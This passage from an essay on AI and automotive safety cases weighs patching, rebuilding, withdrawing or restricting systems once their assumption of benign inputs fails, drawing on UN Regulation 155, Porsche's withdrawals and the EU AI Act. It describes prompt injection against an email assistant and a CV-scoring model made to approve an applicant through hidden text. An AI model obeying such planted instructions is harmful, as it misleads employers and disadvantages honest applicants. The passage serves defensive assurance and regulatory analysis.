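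To bring that below about 1%, each outsider's success rate would have to be at most 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 3,000 campaigns, or 1.5 million messages, with no successes, and the result would apply only to attackers like the testers. Even a carefully rebuilt case might not support the top claim.

### Four criteria for choosing

An owner can get a fair idea of which route it needs by answering four questions:

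1. **How many claims rest on the benign-input assumption?** A few claims suit a patch, and so do many claims if one barrier can make the assumption true again. The two-reviewer estimate shows whether the owner has found most of them.
2. **Can something outside the model cap the harm?** The owner should suppose that an attacker chooses every action the model takes. If the worst result is tolerable, a patch may be enough.
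3. **Can the owner specify the threat?** Without a threat model, it has no standard to test a repair against.
4. **Do the old records exist?** A patch needs the old hazard analysis, the assumptions, the raw test results and a note of which version the testers used. Without them, the owner has very little to keep.

The question about capping harm should usually matter most. With a good cap, the top claim no longer depends much on how the model behaves under attack, so a mistake in the other answers does less damage. For example, the company would have to rebuild its case for the autonomous email assistant, which has a retrained model and a filter but no cap. A patch is enough for the restricted version because it has a cap, even though it uses the old model. The cap also has to be out of the attacker's reach, unlike the safety controllers in the Triton attack.

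If the owner can't cap the harm but can specify the threat, it should expect to rebuild. If it can do neither, a rebuild probably won't succeed, because the owner would have no test for when to stop. Good records make patching or rebuilding less work, but they can't replace a cap on harm.

### Older cars under UN Regulation 155

European carmakers had until July 2024 to decide whether to patch or rebuild the safety cases for their existing models. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cyber security a condition of approval for new vehicles. The carmaker must run a certified security management system, carry out an exhaustive risk assessment of each vehicle type, protect the vehicle against the risks identified and test the protections. According to S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, the rules applied to new vehicle types from July 2022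 and to every vehicle produced from July 2024, including models designed long before.

The regulation allows for a patch. A carmaker may do the risk assessment retrospectively. For vehicle types first approved before July 2024, it may substitute another suitable protection if a listed one is technically impossible. A carmaker that can show it could not have developed the car under a certified management system may instead show that it adequately considered security during development.

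The four criteria give mixed results for an older car. The threat is easy to specify because UNECE lists many attacks, from dishonest staff with access to the carmaker's servers to infected devices plugged into the car. The records are a problem because a carmaker can write a risk assessment in 2023 for a car it designed ten years earlier, but it can't go back and consider security during the design. Capping the harm is also difficult because UNECE's list includes tampering with brake data and the airbag deployment threshold, and drivers rely on brakes and airbags when something else goes wrong.

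Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan, a model from 2014, and most versions of its 718 sports cars in the EU. BusinessLIVE (2024) reports that Porsche considered compliance too costly and slow because it would have had to redevelop the cars' electrical architecture. This explanation is the best evidence of how many claims were affected, and it suggests that no single barrier would have been enough. The criteria would have predicted a rebuild, which Porsche decided wasn't worth the money.

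Other carmakers, or the same ones with other models, withdrew the cars instead. S&P Global Mobility examined press reports about nine discontinued models and confirmed that the regulation was responsible for five: the Porsche Macan, Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi R8 and TT. It estimated that compliance could easily cost more than $1 million even for a small car with few features, so it made sense to withdraw models that sold in small numbers or were nearly due to end production. Carmakers would still have to pay for retrofits on high-volume platforms with several years left.

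A manufacturer could update one car and discontinue another with equally old electronics because the first would sell more. The criteria help estimate how much work re-assurance needs, but an owner must also consider how long it will use the system afterwards. Spending three months rebuilding a safety case may not be worthwhile if the supplier plans to replace the AI model in four months.

### Existing systems under the EU AI Act

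The EU has been more lenient with existing AI systems than with existing car models. Article 15 of the AI Act does require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and it mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and some safety components of regulated products, but probably not ordinary email assistants.

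The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

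Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt as long as their design stays the same. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification. The main exception is for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

David C's post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs and an applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the vendor first sold this tool in 2026 and does not change its design, it can keep selling it to private employers in 2028 without meeting the robustness duty, however many applicants have learned the trick. A similar rule for cars would have allowed Porsche to keep selling the Macan.

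A significant change to the design ends the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, "significant change" means in substance the same as "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that requires a new approval. Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the changed system counts as a new one and should undergo a new conformity assessment. If a person or company other than the original provider makes the change, they take over the provider's duties.

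Formally this is a rebuild, but in practice it may be closer to a patch. Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a provider need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. The provider still has to work out which aspects those are, and for a retrained neural network it may be hard to show that any test result is unaffected.

The definition is also awkward for older systems because it compares a change with what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, and many systems from before the deadline never had that assessment. Schnurr notes the same gap for general-purpose AI systems. Aviation engineers had a similar problem with aircraft whose original approval contained no security analysis.

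A bigger concern is that the rule could discourage defences. Suppose the CV vendor wants to add a filter against hidden text in 2028. Schnurr lists further training and changes to input and output filters among the modifications that may alter a system's risk profile. A cautious vendor might leave the tool vulnerable to keep its exemption, because a repair could bring it under every high-risk requirement at once.

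That fear may be exaggerated. The test in the general product guide is whether a hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased, and a filter that only blocks attacks should do neither. But a filter may reject honest applicants whose CVs have unusual formatting, which would be a new risk. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes end the exemption. A statement that purely protective changes do not end it would solve much of the problem.

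If the provider of a new system describes in its initial assessment both regular retraining against new attacks and limits on how much performance may change, later retraining within those limits should not count as a substantial modification.

The AI Act responds to changes in the system, but attackers can improve while the system stays the same. UN Regulation 155 handles this better by requiring carmakers to confirm at least once a year that their protections still work, and by limiting the certificate for their security management system to three years. Still, an owner's decision to expose a system to attackers could count as a change under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, defines substantial modification similarly, and the test in its draft guidance is whether an update introduces new threat vectors or makes new attack scenarios possible. If regulators applied that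 test to the AI Act, connecting a high-risk system to outside mail for the first time would probably count as a substantial modification.

### Withdrawing a system or restricting its use

An owner that can neither patch nor rebuild its safety case can withdraw the system. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking safety cases and revoke a system's certification when new evidence invalidates its case. For the email company, that evidence could be learning that it would need 3,000 failed attack campaigns when it can run only 50.

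Withdrawing a product from sale does not remove it from use. The EU refused to register new cars that did not meet its cybersecurity rules from July 2024, as CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023) had reported it would. Macans already on the road stayed in use with the same electronics, and Auto Express quotes Porsche as saying that the petrol Macan could also remain on sale for longer outside the EU. Similarly, withdrawing an old AI model from sale does not protect customers who keep running it on their own machines.

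The owner should also consider what people will use instead of the system. If the email company switches its assistant off, some employees may paste outside messages into a public chatbot that the company can't monitor. That could be worse than keeping a restricted assistant with known faults.

Restricting a system means keeping it but making a narrower safety claim. The restriction has to address the harm, and limiting the number of units or users often doesn't. The Drive reports that two high-performance versions of the Porsche 718 could avoid Regulation 155 because Porsche made so few of them. Low production limits the total damage from an attack on those versions, but each car is as easy to attack as before. Similarly, if the email company let only 20 employees use the assistant, an outsider would have fewer mailboxes to target, but any one of them would be enough if its owner had access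 to the salary file.

Limits on what the system can do are more useful here, and the company can usually introduce them quickly. Stopping the assistant from sending anything after it has read outside mail might take a day, while rebuilding the case for full autonomy might take several months. The company can restrict the assistant first, see how much its staff miss the lost functions, and then decide whether the rebuild is worth paying for.
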